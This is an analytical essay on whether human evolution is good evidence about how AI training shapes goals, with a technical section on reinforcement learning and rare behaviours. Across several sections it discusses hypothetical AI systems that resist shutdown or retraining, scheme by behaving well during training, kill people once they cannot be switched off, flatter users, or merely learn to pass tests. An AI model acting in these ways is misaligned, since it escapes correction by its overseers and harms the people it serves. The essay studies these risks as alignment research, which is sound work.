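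Turner then argues that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever accompanies it. In the mazes with red doors, one agent might want reward, another might want to reach doors, and a third might want to reach red things. After 1,000 mazes, each would have collected 1,000 rewards, so the agent that wants reward would have no advantage. In Sober's stricter sense, training here selects for reaching doors, because the reward program checks for doors and ignores colour. But the three wants, like the peahens' possible preferences for big tails or colourful ones, produce the same behaviour, so selection can't favour any of them over the others.

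A reward-seeker and an agent that cares only about the task do equally well only as long as reward and task coincide exactly. Suppose the grading program has a flaw in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and an agent can get the reward for those 20 only by exploiting it. The reward-seeker could then get all 1,000 rewards, while the other agent could get 980. Selection would favour the reward-seeker, if training ever produced one.

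Turner doubts that training would make an agent want reward, at least early on. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, most of those computations will have been about rubbish and bins. Training could strengthen a desire for reward if thoughts about reward were already guiding the agent, but Turner asks why we should expect an early agent to think about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room. He expects agents to come to care about something like tidying first, and then to avoid becoming reward-seekers because reward-seekers do less tidying. This may be right, but it is a claim about how reinforcement learning works, and the human case can't confirm it.

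The same objection applies to the hope that training on good behaviour will produce good goals. A model that tells the truth and a model that says what the graders believe will earn the same reward when the graders know the right answer, but their answers can differ on questions the graders can't check. Anyone who accepts Turner's reply about reward-seekers therefore can't assume that rewarding honesty will produce an honest model. Nor does using evolution to argue that a model won't adopt the values it is rewarded for entitle someone to simply assume that it will seek reward instead.

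Training may never produce a trait that it would reward. A long-range weapon would have helped wolves, but they never evolved one. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer would earn high reward, but that doesn't show that training will produce one, because training can't strengthen scheming in a model that never schemes. Likewise, training may never produce an honest model, even if such a model would get the best score of all.

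### One failure in one trial

When Yudkowsky mentions the only case we know about, and Soares the "one real example" of the development of intelligence, they are also using the human case to support a forecast. Suppose that processes like evolution and training fail to produce a pursuer of their criterion in some share of cases, and that before looking at any of them we consider every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. After k failures in n cases, the chance that the next case fails is

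(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of failure at 50% with no cases and about 67% after one failure in one case, so the human case raises the estimate by about 17 percentage points. The participant who distinguished the claims about X understands Soares to put the chance of catastrophic failure without precautions at perhaps more than 90%. Most of that confidence would have to come from something other than the human case.

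The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who started at 10%, with the confidence justified by one failure in ten earlier cases, would move only to 2/11, or about 18%, after one more failure.

A larger problem is deciding which cases to count:

| Cases counted | Failures | Total | Chance that the next case fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by whether they pursue fitness | 1 | 1 | 2/3, or 67% |
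| People and nine other species, judged in the same way | 10 | 10 | 11/12, or 92% |
| People, Muir's quail and four successful breeding programmes | 2 | 6 | 3/8, or 38% |
| People, judged by whether they care about their children | 0 | 1 | 1/3, or 33% |

Each row is open to objections. Squirrels and warblers don't pursue inclusive fitness, but they could never have formed the idea of it. Related species also share much of their evolutionary history, so ten of them amount to far fewer than ten independent trials. The four breeding successes are faster growth in pigs and in meat chickens, more eggs from laying hens, and tameness in foxes. Those breeders got the traits they selected for, but a pig bred to grow faster doesn't pursue growth. Including these cases changes the question to whether the selector got what they wanted, though an AI developer may care more about that.

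In the last row, Sotala counts the human case as a success, because selection favoured parents who looked after their children and most parents still do. The people and the history are the same as in the first row, and only the description of what selection favoured differs.

We could also disagree about which criterion to use. The same participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay notes that evolution so far looks as much like selection for copies of the information in DNA, in any form including computer simulations, as it does like selection for copies of physical DNA. If people one day moved their minds and genetic records onto computers, they might succeed enormously by the first criterion but would fail completely by the second.

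Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in a comment on Soares's post whether raising a child also counts as developing intelligence. If it does, there are billions of cases, and parents often succeed in passing on at least some of their values. Ngo also pointed out that any solution to the alignment problem will exploit some difference between AI and human evolution. The human example therefore doesn't help distinguish proposals that use such a difference well from those that don't.

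Laplace's rule doesn't determine which row to use. To choose one, we would need to know why people ended up with other goals and whether the same cause operates in training. If we knew that, we could reason from the cause directly, and the tally would add very little.

### Evolution as an illustration

Hubinger and colleagues mostly use evolution to explain an idea, which is its most defensible use. In another online discussion, one defender of the comparison says that it draws attention to features of AI training that make misalignment more likely, and that people can then stop thinking about evolution and reason about AI.

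Selection acts on what a system does in the situations it meets. As a commenter in a separate discussion of the evolution analogy points out, training only imposes rules of the form "in situations like these, behave like this", never the rule "pursue X". Many goals are compatible with such rules. Which one a model ends up with depends on the learning procedure's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some solutions (such as simpler ones) before others.

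These cases show that a trained system can end up with a wrong goal. Counting the possible goals is an unreliable way to judge how likely that is, though some writers argue that training will probably find a wrong goal because there are many more wrong goals than right ones. In 2022 Caballero and colleagues trained a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. One of the training sets contained only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A vast number of functions give the right answer for all 992 pairs, and a typical one gets only about 1 in 20,000 of the other sums right. Based on that count, we would expect the network to get almost all new sums wrong, but networks trained in this way do learn to generalise.

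Gradient descent is much more likely to find some solutions than others. This helps when a network is learning to add, because the rule for addition is much simpler than a list of unrelated answers. It's less obvious that "tell the truth" is simpler for a network than "say what the graders believe".

Soares also gives an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. He argues that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, because one logic underlies them all, so training on enough tasks pulls a system towards general ability. He sees no equally strong pull towards the goals its developers prefer, since a good planner can serve almost any goal. A good planner also has a reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could do little towards that goal afterwards. This gives it an incentive to override any training to accept shutdown. *Sharp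 Left Turn*, which defends this view, likewise says that the prediction rests on specific dynamics and is more than an observation that abilities have spread further than good behaviour.

Ngo accepts that accurate thinking has a common logic, and that coherent pursuit of goals does too. But he asks why a system should begin to pursue goals coherently at about the same time as it acquires superhuman scientific ability. Before the industrial revolution, he suggests, someone might have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so people who learned to harness enormous amounts of energy would soon be able to create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making even a small amount of matter takes a huge amount of energy. Soares would need some reason to think that the corresponding quantities are more favourable to his argument in the case of AI, and the history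 of our species doesn't provide one.

### How far would behaviour change?

Sotala thinks people confuse two versions of the argument from evolution. In the weak version, which he accepts, drives can outlive their original usefulness, so we have no particular reason to expect an AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting to keep pursuing the goal we intended when the setting changes enough. In the strong version, people now do things that have nothing to do with fitness, so we have strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its intended goal until it is practically unrecognisable. Sotala rejects the strong version because most people still want children.

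The critic who brought up smallpox replies that the weak version is enough reason to expect a catastrophe, because drives differ in how closely they specify behaviour. The drive to breathe is almost the same thing as breathing. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death specify almost no particular behaviour, so people have to work out how to satisfy them, and what they decide to do can change completely when the facts change.

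For AI, this means that a system's behaviour could change abruptly while its goal stayed the same. The critic imagines a system whose only goal is to make tiny metal squiggles, a stock example of a worthless goal. As long as people can switch it off, it makes them happy so that they let it keep making squiggles. An observer during training would therefore see a system that makes people happy. If people lose the power to switch it off, it kills them and continues making squiggles.

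Sotala answers that it needn't be alarming when an old drive leads to new actions. A tribal warrior might find modern office life contemptible, but we understand his wish for respect and glory, and he might come to see that our society offers other ways to get them. Sotala thinks we would generally still be happy with the results if an AI's drives carried over to new situations as human drives have.

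Sotala's answer works if the AI starts with drives that we share or at least approve of. People from distant centuries can understand each other because they have much the same drives. The squiggle-maker had a different drive from the start, and its good behaviour hid this. So Sotala and his critic disagree about which drives training will produce, and the fact that people still love their children doesn't settle that.

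### Would it be better news if people did pursue fitness?

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, doubts that the human case should make us more worried about AI. Suppose natural selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes. By analogy, training might produce models that cared only about preserving their weights. Such a model would have reason to resist further training and to get rid of anyone who might attempt it. Garfinkel argues that if discovering such single-minded people would have been alarming, it is odd to be alarmed as well by the discovery that people don't care only about their genes.

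Probability theory supports the form of this argument, because the two possible answers to a question can't both raise someone's estimate of a danger. Suppose someone puts the probability of danger at 40% and thinks people are equally likely to care only about their genes or not. If learning that they do would raise the estimate to 60%, learning that they don't must lower it to 20%, since the two estimates have to average 40%.

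Garfinkel calls the argument a little sophistic and isn't sure he endorses it. Its weak point is the choice of parallel. Genes correspond to weights in some respects, but inclusive fitness is a selection criterion and corresponds to loss or reward. If evolution had reliably produced creatures that pursued its criterion, developers would have some reason to expect models that pursue theirs. They would then know what goal to expect and could try to choose a safe criterion, though that might be very hard. On this parallel, people's failure to pursue fitness is mildly bad news.

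Garfinkel also looks at narrower examples. Genes that stopped people from setting themselves on fire were more likely to survive, and people strongly want to avoid being on fire. People who committed random acts of violence often died or became outcasts for it, and most people now find it very hard to kill. But strong incentives can overcome this aversion, a small minority barely feel it, and it seems weaker when the method is unfamiliar, such as a drone strike rather than a rock. He gives the human record a B minus as evidence that rewarding peaceful behaviour will produce peaceful AI systems.

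The drone strike is more informative than the birth rate because it shows an aversion weakening as situations become less like those in which the aversion evolved. But one commenter considers even Garfinkel's B minus too generous unless AI systems train in situations much like those of our ancestors. The commenter thinks the human case teaches almost nothing more to someone who already accepts that many goals can fit the same training.

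### Selection on people who understand fitness

Selection had little chance to favour a wish for inclusive fitness before people could understand the idea. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has proposed a thought experiment in which selection continues for much longer on humans who understand fitness. This is relevant to step 6 because a model might learn what its selection criterion is while it is still being trained.

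Suppose that for thousands of generations, only the tenth of people with the highest inclusive fitness passed on their genes. A taste for small families would soon disappear. Some of the descendants might want to spread their genes for its own sake. Others might have new substitute traits, such as a passion for babies and a horror of contraception. Others might care mainly about something unrelated, such as their religion, and have large families only because they know their beliefs would otherwise die out with their line.

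People with different goals could all have the same number of descendants, so even severe selection for descendants might not determine what people wanted. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for the corresponding possibility in AI, where a model learns what its base objective is and pursues it only as a means to another goal. They separately consider whether long training would make a model adopt the base objective as its own or only pretend to.

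Longer selection would bring people's behaviour closer to what was selected for, at least while the selection continued. If it then stopped, people who loved babies would probably keep having them, while people who had large families only for religious reasons could have small ones.

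## Is training enough like evolution for the comparison to hold?

Step 5 of the argument from evolution claims that training resembles natural selection in whatever respects made people turn out as they did. The two processes differ in many ways, but most of these don't matter here. For example, brains are made of cells and computers of silicon, but that doesn't explain why people use contraception. A difference matters if it changes which traits can arise, and so which ones are missing. It also matters if it changes which of several high-scoring traits the process produces, and so how often we get a substitute.

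### Genomes, brains and weights

The human genome has about three billion letters, while an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genes can't specify the connections one by one. They influence how the brain grows, how it learns and what it finds rewarding, and experience then shapes many of the connections. Natural selection changes only the genes, whereas gradient descent directly changes a model's weights, which are more like the connections in a brain.

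Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, bases an objection on this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly increase. He thinks the human case can't support it, because people's abilities grew rapidly only when culture let them keep what earlier generations had learned. But he applies the same reasoning to goals. Even if a brain changes only twice a second, it changes about 1.2 billion times in 20 years. Then the person dies, most of what the brain learned is lost, and selection slightly shifts the mix of genes in the population.

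Pope concludes from this that the human case isn't an example of misgeneralisation, because evolution didn't train people in the Stone Age and then move those same people to modern Seoul. A baby born in Seoul today has much the same genes as a Stone Age baby, but starts learning afresh from very different experiences. Similarly, if a developer trained two copies of a network from scratch on different data, we would expect them to behave differently.

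This explains some human behaviours better than others. A couple who think of one child as a normal family probably learned that from the people around them. But a forager who grew up on roots and honey would presumably like chocolate at the first bite, without any new learning.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on the same dispute, adds that evolution faced an impossible task, because genes would have to make adults want something highly abstract wherever they grew up. AI developers would be in the same position if they could choose only a network's design and training settings, and never adjust what it learned. "Impossible" may be too strong, since genes do seem to make people wary of particular things. One commenter on Pope's essay thinks they plausibly encode a concept as complex as "snake". But inclusive fitness, unlike a snake, has no recognisable shape.

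Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) questions why any of this should be reassuring. If each generation is a fresh training run, what people want depends heavily on the details of their training, and developers likewise change the data and methods for each new model.

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about what it would take to repeat evolution's failure. According to Pope, a developer would have to deliberately build a learning process whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more computation than the process supervising it, and then let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz thinks overly weak supervision would be enough, even if nobody intended the result. Pope replies that his list covers only failures with the same cause as evolution's. He says AI systems might go wrong for other reasons, but evolution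 isn't evidence about those failures.

Pope illustrates this with Evo-Inc, a car company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but Pope argues that other carmakers have nothing to learn from that. Mowshowitz answers that if such a company had built the world's best cars and dominated the market, we would learn something worrying about how companies make decisions.

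Mowshowitz and Pope disagree about whether what people turned out to care about is evidence about AI. Mowshowitz argues that if people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, we would surely have changed our expectations about AI, so the fact that they didn't must also be evidence. Pope replies that even if trained agents always did exactly what they were trained to do, the two levels of human learning would still have led modern people to behave very differently from their ancestors.

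Suppose we start with a 50% chance that trained systems don't reliably keep their goals in new situations, and that if they don't, people were certain to depart from fitness. If people had only a 50% chance of departing from fitness even when such systems do keep their goals, the human case raises our estimate that they don't from 50% to 67%. If that chance was 98%, as someone who agrees with Pope might say, our estimate rises only to 50.5%. The human case is therefore some evidence, as Mowshowitz says. But 98% seems closer to the truth, because for nearly all of our history no animal could have formed the idea of fitness. Mowshowitz accepts that if the result was close to inevitable, we should discuss the mechanisms that made it so.

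The two levels mainly affect substitute traits. Selection can shape an adult's motives only through growth and built-in rewards, so it has to rely on proxies such as sweetness. The two levels also help explain a missing trait, the wish for inclusive fitness, since genes could hardly make such a wish inborn.

### Which part of training corresponds to evolution?

Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, also compares human learning to training in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He compares the genome to the program that a developer writes to train a network. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a model learns from the text it is given without any change to its weights.

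| In people | Pope and Byrnes | Buckman |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Choosing the network's design and training settings | Gradient descent |
| Learning during a lifetime | Gradient descent | In-context learning |

Midler and Vazquez (2026, *eLife*) treat evolution as setting the starting point from which a network learns, which is closer to Byrnes's view. They contrast this with genetic algorithms, which improve networks only through selection. These algorithms score a population of networks and fill the next generation with randomly altered copies of the best.

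Buckman's match becomes more plausible as models do more between updates. A recent model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and reinforcement learning may score only the answer. One commenter on Pope's essay asks whether this brings the two levels back. Another replies that training can also use that reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also starts each problem with what it learned earlier, unlike a newborn. The reply is a good one, but part of the difference disappears if developers score only final answers.

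### One number or billions

Selection gets little information from each wolf. Suppose half of all pups survive to breed, and only their genes determine which half. Each pup either survives to breed or doesn't, which provides at most one bit of information. That outcome doesn't show whether a surviving pup was helped by its legs, its teeth or its temperament.

Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight at every step. If all n weights in a model were instead changed at random, as mutation might change them, a small step would typically change the loss by only about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length along the slope. With a million weights, that is about a thousandth as much. Half of the random steps would also make the model worse. Large populations can partly make up for this by trying many changes at once. Midler and Vazquez note that genetic algorithms can learn complex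 tasks about as well as gradient descent.

The amount of information also depends on the kind of training. A model learning to predict text has a right answer to learn from at every word. In reinforcement learning, a model may write a long computer program and then find out only whether the program passed its tests. The update still changes billions of weights, but every change depends on that one result. This kind of reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more than text prediction does.

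In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, Simplicia makes a good case for optimism. She attributes people's odd collection of desires to sparse feedback. Natural selection acted only on how well genes spread, so it kept whatever drives were the easiest way to spread them. Developers can provide billions of examples of the outputs they want, which leaves much less room for odd drives.

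This difference affects both missing and substitute traits. Gradient descent can build on improvements so slight that chance would usually eliminate them in a population of animals, so fewer useful traits should be missing. More examples also expose more substitutes, but they can't remove a substitute that gives the right answer every time. The online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point about chatbots. It notes that "do what's genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data equally well. More ratings from the same people wouldn't distinguish the two unless some of them could tell when a pleasing answer had harmed them.

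### A target that moves

Sotala points out that the traits evolution favours keep changing, while the people who train an AI model can keep the target fixed. A commenter in the same discussion replies that reinforcement learning against changing opponents also has a changing target.

A program that learns Go by playing against itself shows what the commenter means. An opening that beats last week's version may lose to this week's, and training then discourages a move it used to reward. Winning remains the criterion, just as inclusive fitness remains the criterion while a species evolves longer and then shorter fur. Developers also have to check that the program isn't just beating a weak opponent. Pope mentions in his reply to Mowshowitz that they test each version against a range of opponents, mostly earlier versions of itself.

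Sotala's distinction therefore works well for a model that predicts a fixed collection of text, and less well for much of reinforcement learning. A fixed target is also not always safer, because changing the conditions during training can expose a substitute trait if the change makes the proxy the model relies on stop working. For example, the agent that heads for red things would start to fail if the developer painted half the doors blue, and training could then correct it.

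A change in what is selected for can help or hinder the development of a missing trait. New conditions may make the first stage of the trait useful, as the long starvation periods apparently did for bacteria that could take in a little citrate. They may also remove that advantage before the second stage appears.

How fast conditions change also matters. Mowshowitz writes that reproduction kept culture in check better when culture changed slowly. For example, some religious communities had no children, which limited their size. Culture now changes greatly within one human lifetime, too fast for selection to keep up. Developers can retrain a model in far less time than a human generation, but the model's circumstances can also change quickly.

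### Looking ahead, looking inside and trying again

Developers have foresight, which natural selection lacks. Byrnes removes this difference from the comparison by replacing evolution with an imaginary demigod called Ev, who designs people 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a brain that can learn, an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food when they are hungry. She tests her design in Africa, makes some corrections and then leaves people alone until 2025.

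When Ev returns, she finds people taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them. Others explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house. Each of Ev's choices made sense in the Africa where she tested it. But people invented things she hadn't thought of, and some of these inventions appealed more strongly to the drives she had installed than anything in Africa did.

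Ev was careless in some ways, and Byrnes hopes developers will do better, though he adds that surprises look easy to predict afterwards. Simplicia, in *The Standard Analogy*, thinks that aliens watching our ancestors could have predicted that civilised people would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. That seems plausible for sugar, but it is harder to believe that the aliens would have predicted astrology columns.

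Developers also have tools that Ev didn't use. They can test a model before release, look inside it and, most importantly for Byrnes, supervise it while it works. But he worries about future systems that keep finding new ideas and options without a person checking each step, and tests can't cover options that nobody has thought of yet.

Looking inside a network has worked in small cases. Simplicia mentions one trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Researchers confirmed that it had learned a real method of modular addition. Large models are much harder to interpret. According to *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page from the book's supplement, developers who want a new ability get a mostly working answer that no engineer chose. An optimiser happened to find it by adjusting a hundred billion numbers.

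Retraining a model that fails a test may not fix its goal. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a bad learned goal, and a test catches 18 of them and passes all the good ones. If the developer discards the models that fail, only 2 of the remaining 82 have a bad goal. If the developer instead retrains the 18 until they pass, some may now have a better goal, but others may only have learned to pass the test, and the developer can't use the same test to find out how many. Doomimir, the pessimist in the dialogue, says that training has optimised today's well-behaved chatbots for seeming good to people.

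Foresight helps most with missing traits, because a developer who wants a certain behaviour can write examples of it. Foresight also helps with substitute traits, but only if someone thinks of a situation in which the substitute would produce different behaviour from the intended trait, or finds the substitute by looking inside the model.

### Models that already have the concepts

Squirrels evolved an urge to bury nuts without any understanding of winter. Developers, by contrast, train a modern language model to act as an assistant only after it has been trained on an enormous amount of text. By then it can already represent ideas such as honesty, kindness and inclusive fitness.

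*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026) emphasises that no dog's genes contain the idea of what people want from a dog, whereas a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 can give a good list of what they want and can also define inclusive fitness. Training can connect concepts like these to the model's behaviour. The essay gives the example of models that recognise when a distressed user holds an irrational belief and gently point it out. These models sometimes flatter the user's delusion instead, which the essay attributes to training that also rewards them for being enjoyable to talk to.

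A commenter on Byrnes's review similarly contrasts the few crude desires that Ev gave people with the court cases, philosophy books and millions of personal stories that models have presumably learned from. Byrnes replies that this misses his main concern, which is that a system that understands people and starts out with good motives may still lose those motives as it makes its own discoveries.

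A model can also understand a value without having it. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's supplement, observes that you don't have to be drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Similarly, a model can predict and imitate friendly people without being friendly.

The text a model is pretrained on covers rewards, graders and safety tests as well as honesty. Turner doubted that training would produce reward-seekers, partly because he saw no reason for an early agent to think about reward. But a pretrained model may have a concept of reward before it receives any. This also weakens his use of humans as an example. Our ancestors may have failed to pursue inclusive fitness because they lacked the concept, and that reason doesn't apply to a model that can explain how its own training works.

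The difference therefore supports both optimists and pessimists. It makes possible traits that evolution could hardly have produced, including a direct concern for human welfare and a direct concern for reward. Substitute traits can still arise, because training may tie the model's behaviour to what the grader believes when the developers wanted it tied to what is true.

### Dogs

People who reject evolution as a model for training often prefer selective breeding. A breeder chooses the selection criterion and much of the animals' surroundings, as a developer chooses the rewards and the training data. The essay on selective breeding argues that whether dogs maximise their fitness is the wrong question, since people bred them for how they behave around humans. By that standard they have turned out well. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone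 cortisol, and seeing a human face triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds rarely attack people unprompted.

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry also compare AI development to domestication, in *The Selfish Machine*. Against the argument that competition between AI systems will make them selfish, as natural selection often does to animals, they reply that people can favour docile systems as long as people decide which ones to keep. They accept that systems that went feral and copied themselves without human control could be very dangerous. Their argument is about selection among whole AI systems, so we can't infer much from it about which goal gradient descent will produce inside one of them.

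In *The Standard Analogy*, Simplicia expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and loyalty would still be roughly loyal when they became cleverer than us. Doomimir answers with the cannibal beetles and the bullying hens. Simplicia accepts those cases but thinks a breeder who had considered what the selection rewarded could have predicted them.

The breeding essay raises a worry about its own example of dogs. If they were superintelligent, they might love good owners so much that they would replace us with better ones. No dog has ever been able to do this, so ten thousand years of loyalty don't show that dogs wouldn't do it if they could. Domestication is good evidence that a carefully chosen criterion can produce a welcome substitute trait, but it is little evidence of what would happen to that trait if the animal became far more capable than its breeder.

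Breeding is also a poor guide to missing traits, because breeding, like natural selection, depends on useful variants arising. As Simplicia says, nobody expects to breed an animal that speaks perfect English, but training has produced models that write it.

### Learning within one life

Pope prefers to compare training with learning in one person's brain, because prediction errors and rewards shape both. He thinks human learning is much more informative than evolution about training, though he doesn't claim it is very informative. He has at least learned from it that a system can learn language from far less text than GPT-4 needed.

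On this comparison, the selection criterion is the brain's own reward signals. Inclusive fitness matters only because it shaped those signals long ago. People don't simply pursue the signals either. Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine, and that a theory of reinforcement learning which predicts he would must be wrong. Most people care about their friends and children, not about the brain activity that accompanies seeing them. This is encouraging if a developer's rewards can lead a model to care about people in the same way.

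But Byrnes also sees a less encouraging long-term pattern. Even if someone refuses cocaine all their life, their society keeps inventing stronger temptations. Ice cream, video games and social media satisfy old drives more directly than earlier pleasures did, and he fears that AI companions could do the same for the drives behind friendship and love.

Children can't choose what their brains find rewarding. The breeding essay points out that people sometimes enjoy bullying, cheating and revenge, while developers can choose to reward only good behaviour. That is an advantage if developers can recognise good behaviour. But natural selection tested the brain's rewards over millions of years, whereas developers may use a new reward for the first time on their newest model.

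Lifetime learning is the closest of these comparisons for substitute traits, because it concerns how a learning system acquires motives from rewards. But nobody can list all the rewards that a particular person's brain has produced, so it is hard to say how far that person's goals depart from them. Models also have quirks that people mostly lack. One example, from the breeding essay, is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

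### How defenders answer

Defenders of the comparison know about most of these differences. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* says that gradient descent and natural selection have much in common because both blindly adjust a system's internals until it behaves as required. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the squirrel's shallow urges as only one example of how this can go wrong, and expects some kind of trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. On this view, developers resemble natural selection, despite their intelligence, because they too select behaviour without knowing what mechanism will produce it.

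Doomimir adds that human evolution is our only example of one optimisation process producing a general intelligence. Dog breeding can't replace it as an example, since nobody has bred a generally intelligent dog. A child's learning can't either, if we accept that evolution had already built the system that does the learning. But Ngo's question about whether raising a child should count still applies, since children acquire nearly all of their knowledge and many of their motives after birth.

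Evolution and training do both work by blind adjustment, as the defenders say, but that common factor is very general. The network that learned modular arithmetic also came from blind adjustment, and it learned exactly what the researchers wanted. Doomimir doesn't dispute that result, but he thinks arithmetic is a special case, because the simplest rule that fits the examples is also likely to be right for larger numbers. He argues that human values are a far smaller target. If a good future required 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, a goal chosen at random would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being good enough, and he expects current methods to supply only a few of those bits.

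The figure of 100 bits is an assumption, though, and training doesn't choose goals at random. Simplicia suspects the target is larger, and that a decent approximation of human values might be worth nearly as much as a perfect copy, just as a plausible reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play would be worth having. She also thinks a model gets most of its abilities by imitating how people solve problems. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model, often with a penalty for straying too far from what it would have written before. Her case is much stronger when reinforcement learning only slightly adjusts a good imitation of people than when it produces most of the model's abilities.

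## Can training miss a behaviour that it would reward?

No wolf has a long-range weapon, so selection can't make such weapons more common. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can strengthen only behaviours that the model tries.

The parallel isn't exact, because a gene that no wolf carries has a frequency of zero, while a language model gives every possible piece of text some probability, even if it is one in a trillion. For a model, we need to know how rare a behaviour must be for training to miss it.

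### How hard training pushes on a rare action

Suppose a model chooses between several actions and has a score z(a) for each action a. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^z(a) / (sum of e^z(b) over all actions b)

If action b earns a reward of r(b), the model's expected reward is

J = sum of π(b) × r(b) over all actions b

Training changes each score in proportion to the effect that a small change in it would have on J. Raise the score of a by a tiny amount ε. The probability of a then grows by ε × π(a) × (1 − π(a)). Probabilities must add up to 1, so every other action b loses ε × π(a) × π(b). Divided by ε, the change in J is

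π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − (sum of π(a)π(b)r(b) over the other actions)

Every term contains π(a). If we take it outside the brackets, what remains is r(a) minus the sum of π(b)r(b) over all actions, including a itself. That sum is J, so

push on a's score = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

Training raises an action's score if the action earns more reward than the model's current average, but the increase is proportional to how often the model already takes that action.

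Suppose action A has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5, action B has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a reward of 1, and all other actions earn nothing. The average reward, J, is then about 0.05. The push on A is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, while the push on B is about 10⁻⁹ × 0.95. B is the best action, but the push on A is almost 50 million times as strong. With a step size of 0.4, B's score would need about 2.6 billion updates at this rate to rise by 1. The rate also falls as A becomes more likely, because J rises towards 0.5 and B's advantage over the average shrinks.

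*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that this procedure eventually finds the best action if it uses the exact push for every action. After t updates, the expected reward is guaranteed to be within 1/(c²t) of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. For B, c is at most 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee is useless until about 10¹⁸ updates have passed. Training may take far fewer updates than that, but small differences in the starting probabilities can matter a lot. In one of the paper's examples, three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Training converges quickly if the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%. If those two probabilities are swapped, training stalls for a long time on the second-best action.

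Real training can't calculate the exact push, so it estimates it from samples. According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), the sampled version also settles on the best-rewarded behaviour eventually, but is just as sensitive to the starting probabilities. If B starts with a probability of 1 in a billion, it has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples. Even if it did appear, one update with a step size of 0.4 would raise its probability to only about 1.5 in a billion.

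Evolution's frequency update, p′ = p × w / w̄, changes a type's share by an amount proportional to p × (w − w̄), which has the same form as the push. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this expression gives the change in the share itself in evolution, but the change in the score in softmax training. Converting a change in score into a change in probability introduces a second factor of π(a). If the rewards in the example were fitnesses, B would double relative to A in every generation and overtake it after 27. A rare variant therefore spreads more easily in evolution than in softmax training, once it exists and has escaped the bad luck that eliminates most new mutations.

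Training can also make a behaviour hard to reach by discouraging it earlier. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a coin game in which the learner wins by matching its opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the softmax learner hardly ever shows tails, so it is slow to learn that tails now wins.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, has the model write several full answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every answer fails, every reward equals the average of 0, so the rewards from that problem don't change the model. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers will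 include a successful one only about 0.8% of the time.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded models only for producing one film quotation, and trained some copies on examples of the quotation beforehand.

| Model | Produces the quotation before reinforcement learning | After |
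|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, after examples | 42.8% | 100% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest model learned nothing until it had seen examples. Here, 0% means no successes in 10,000 samples.

A model may have every part of a skill and still not learn the whole skill from training that rewards it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. All three models could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required a chain of them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on such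 chains, two of the models still solved none.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to about 48%. Qu found in its logs that before training it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were apparently enough for learning to start, though nobody could have seen them in the test results.

### Bringing rare behaviours within reach

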